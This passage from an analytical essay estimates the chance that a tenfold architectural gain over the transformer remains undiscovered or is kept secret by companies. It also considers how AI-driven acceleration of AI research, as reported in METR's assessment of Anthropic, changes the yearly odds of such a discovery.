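The survey of technological trends gives a much lower figure. At most two of its 38 trends, or 5%, had a large jump that came from a simple idea. Counts of multiple discovery suggest that searchers find perhaps 60% of the ideas within their reach, so about 9% of the trends would have had such an idea within reach. With a p of 9% and a d of 0.6, the chance that one is still missing is about 4%. This is probably too low for architectures, because a large jump in that survey meant a century of ordinary progress, while a tenfold multiplier is only about two years of ordinary progress.

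We don't need to apply the update to old mathematical problems, because people had already searched for the answers and failed. GPT-6 Astra then settled 7% of Thomas Bloom's 68 hard conjectures, and people and AI systems together had settled 25% by the end of October. But a conjecture always has an answer, and there may be no tenfold gain to find in architecture. If there is a 50% chance that one exists, these figures fall to about 4% and 13%. Many of the answers weren't simple, so counting only the simple ones would lower the figures further.

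A middle case with a p of 25% and a d of 0.7 gives 9%. The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Assumptions | p | d | Chance that a tenfold change is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network record | 50% | 0.7 | 23% |
| Technological trends | 9% | 0.6 | 4% |
| Middle case | 25% | 0.7 | 9% |
| Middle case, but an average wait of eight years, as for the gate on attention outputs | 25% | 0.4 | 17% |
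| Middle case, but nearly all gains show up in small tests | 25% | 0.9 | 3% |
| Frequent gains and long waits | 50% | 0.4 | 38% |
| Rare gains and good small tests | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |

All the rows are based on the assumptions that at most one such change is missing and that nobody has found one since 2017. The value of p in the middle case is a compromise between the classes, not a measurement. Somebody who thinks the transformer was a unique piece of luck has reason to use a lower value.

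A single value of d combines kinds of change that searchers may find at very different rates. Suppose 60% of tenfold changes show a clear benefit in small models, and searchers have found 90% of those. The other 40% show little benefit in small models, and searchers have found 40% of them. Overall, they have found 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, as in the middle case. Of the 30% still missing, 24 percentage points are changes that show little benefit in small models. On these assumptions, a missing tenfold change is four times as likely to show little benefit in small models as to show a clear one.

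Architecture research is about as likely as not to have missed a twofold gain, even if it is unlikely to have missed a tenfold one. The same record contains two architectural changes that gave at least a twofold gain, the transformer and mixture-of-experts, or about 1.6 in nine years. Several such changes could be missing at once, so the simple update rule no longer fits, but we can multiply 1.6 by the share that searchers haven't found. If that share is 30%, the expected number missing is about 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 39%. The share may be higher, because searchers can more easily overlook a twofold gain than a tenfold one, or credit it to something else, as happened with the gate. If they have missed 60%, the chance is 62%.

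### Gains that companies keep secret

A gain missing from the published literature may already be in use. The leading companies sell access to their models and seldom describe how they built them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions show that Anthropic has results it considers worth hiding, though not that these include a tenfold architectural change.

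In the middle case, there is a 9% chance that a tenfold change exists but is missing from the published literature. If we guess that there is a one in four chance that some company already has it and is keeping it secret, the chance that nobody has it falls to about 7%. A company with a tenfold advantage could match its rivals at a tenth of the cost, or train a model that they would need ten times the computing to equal. Rivals would notice that, and employees who change jobs carry ideas with them, so the secret would probably not last many years. A twofold advantage would be much easier to hide among differences in data and budget.

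Companies that hide their results also repeat one another's failures. But researchers who can't see a rival's design can't copy it, so secrecy may lead some to keep working on approaches they would otherwise have dropped. The gain in variety is probably modest, since all these companies began with the same published transformer and hire from the same universities.

### The chance of a discovery in a given year

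The estimates so far are of the chance that a tenfold change exists. The chance that somebody finds it next year is much smaller, because the change has to exist and the search has to succeed within that year.

If the average wait for a missing change is another eight years, the chance of finding it in any one year is about 12%. With a 9% chance that it exists, the chance of a discovery next year is 0.09 × 0.12, or about 1.1%. New hardware can also make a change feasible during the year. In the middle case this happens about 3% of the time, but researchers would find most of those changes in a later year, so they add about half a percentage point to the chance of a discovery next year.

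Someone could therefore think it quite possible that the field has missed a large gain and still not expect anyone to find it next year. Even in the table's most favourable row, where the chance that such a change exists is 38%, the chance of finding one that is already feasible is under 5% a year.

### AI systems as new searchers

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the search for AI improvements is speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's performance data, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

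The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

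Models improve through both more computing and better methods, so if overall progress doubles while computing's contribution stays the same, the contribution from methods must more than double. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress per year. For the total to reach two units, methods must now contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. Cotra (2026) uses this kind of reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate that Anthropic finds compute multipliers two to three times as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

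Researchers also need computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computing. Tripling the rate with the same computing then requires nine times the labour. Easy gains also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

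None of this shows that AI has found an architecture change that gives a tenfold gain. Compute multipliers include gains from better data and training methods, and many small gains can add up to fast progress. *Q* (2026), a survey of public records of discovery, found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities, somewhat for mathematics, and not dramatically for optimizations. It adds that AI companies may be making discoveries they don't disclose.

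If AI made searchers 2.5 times as fast at finding every kind of change, the yearly chance of finding a missing one would rise from 12% to 27%, and the chance of a discovery next year from 1.1% to about 2.5%. But AI systems may speed up only part of the search. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If λ is the share of apples within its reach, the share still unpicked is

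λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h),

where h and a measure the human and AI effort so far. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that people alone would have left half the apples. Enough AI effort to clear nine in ten of the remaining low apples leaves 0.03 + 0.20 = 23% of the total. Doubling the AI effort brings this down only to about 20%, because nearly everything left is near the top.

λ isn't fixed, because each new generation of AI can reach higher in the tree, and models have improved a lot since Cunningham and Shetty published in April. But Cunningham and Shetty depict the training of large models as a tree with most of its remaining apples near the top, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. That matches the case in which four in five of the missing changes do little in small models. If AI speeds up only the search for the other fifth, the chance of a discovery next year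 rises only from 1.1% to 1.4%. An agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person still has to wait for a large training run and pay for the processors.

AI agents could also share people's blind spots, since they learn from the same papers. Prime Intellect's agents produced no fundamentally new method, even though they knew that something better than their starting point existed. Agents looking for a tenfold improvement on the transformer would not have that advantage, because nobody knows whether one exists.

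How much we would learn from another year of failure also depends on which possibility is true. If searchers had a 27% chance of finding any missing change, finding none would lower the chance that one exists from 9% to 6.7%. If the speed-up did not apply to the changes that people overlook, searchers would still have a 12% chance of finding one, and failure would lower the chance that one exists only to 8%.
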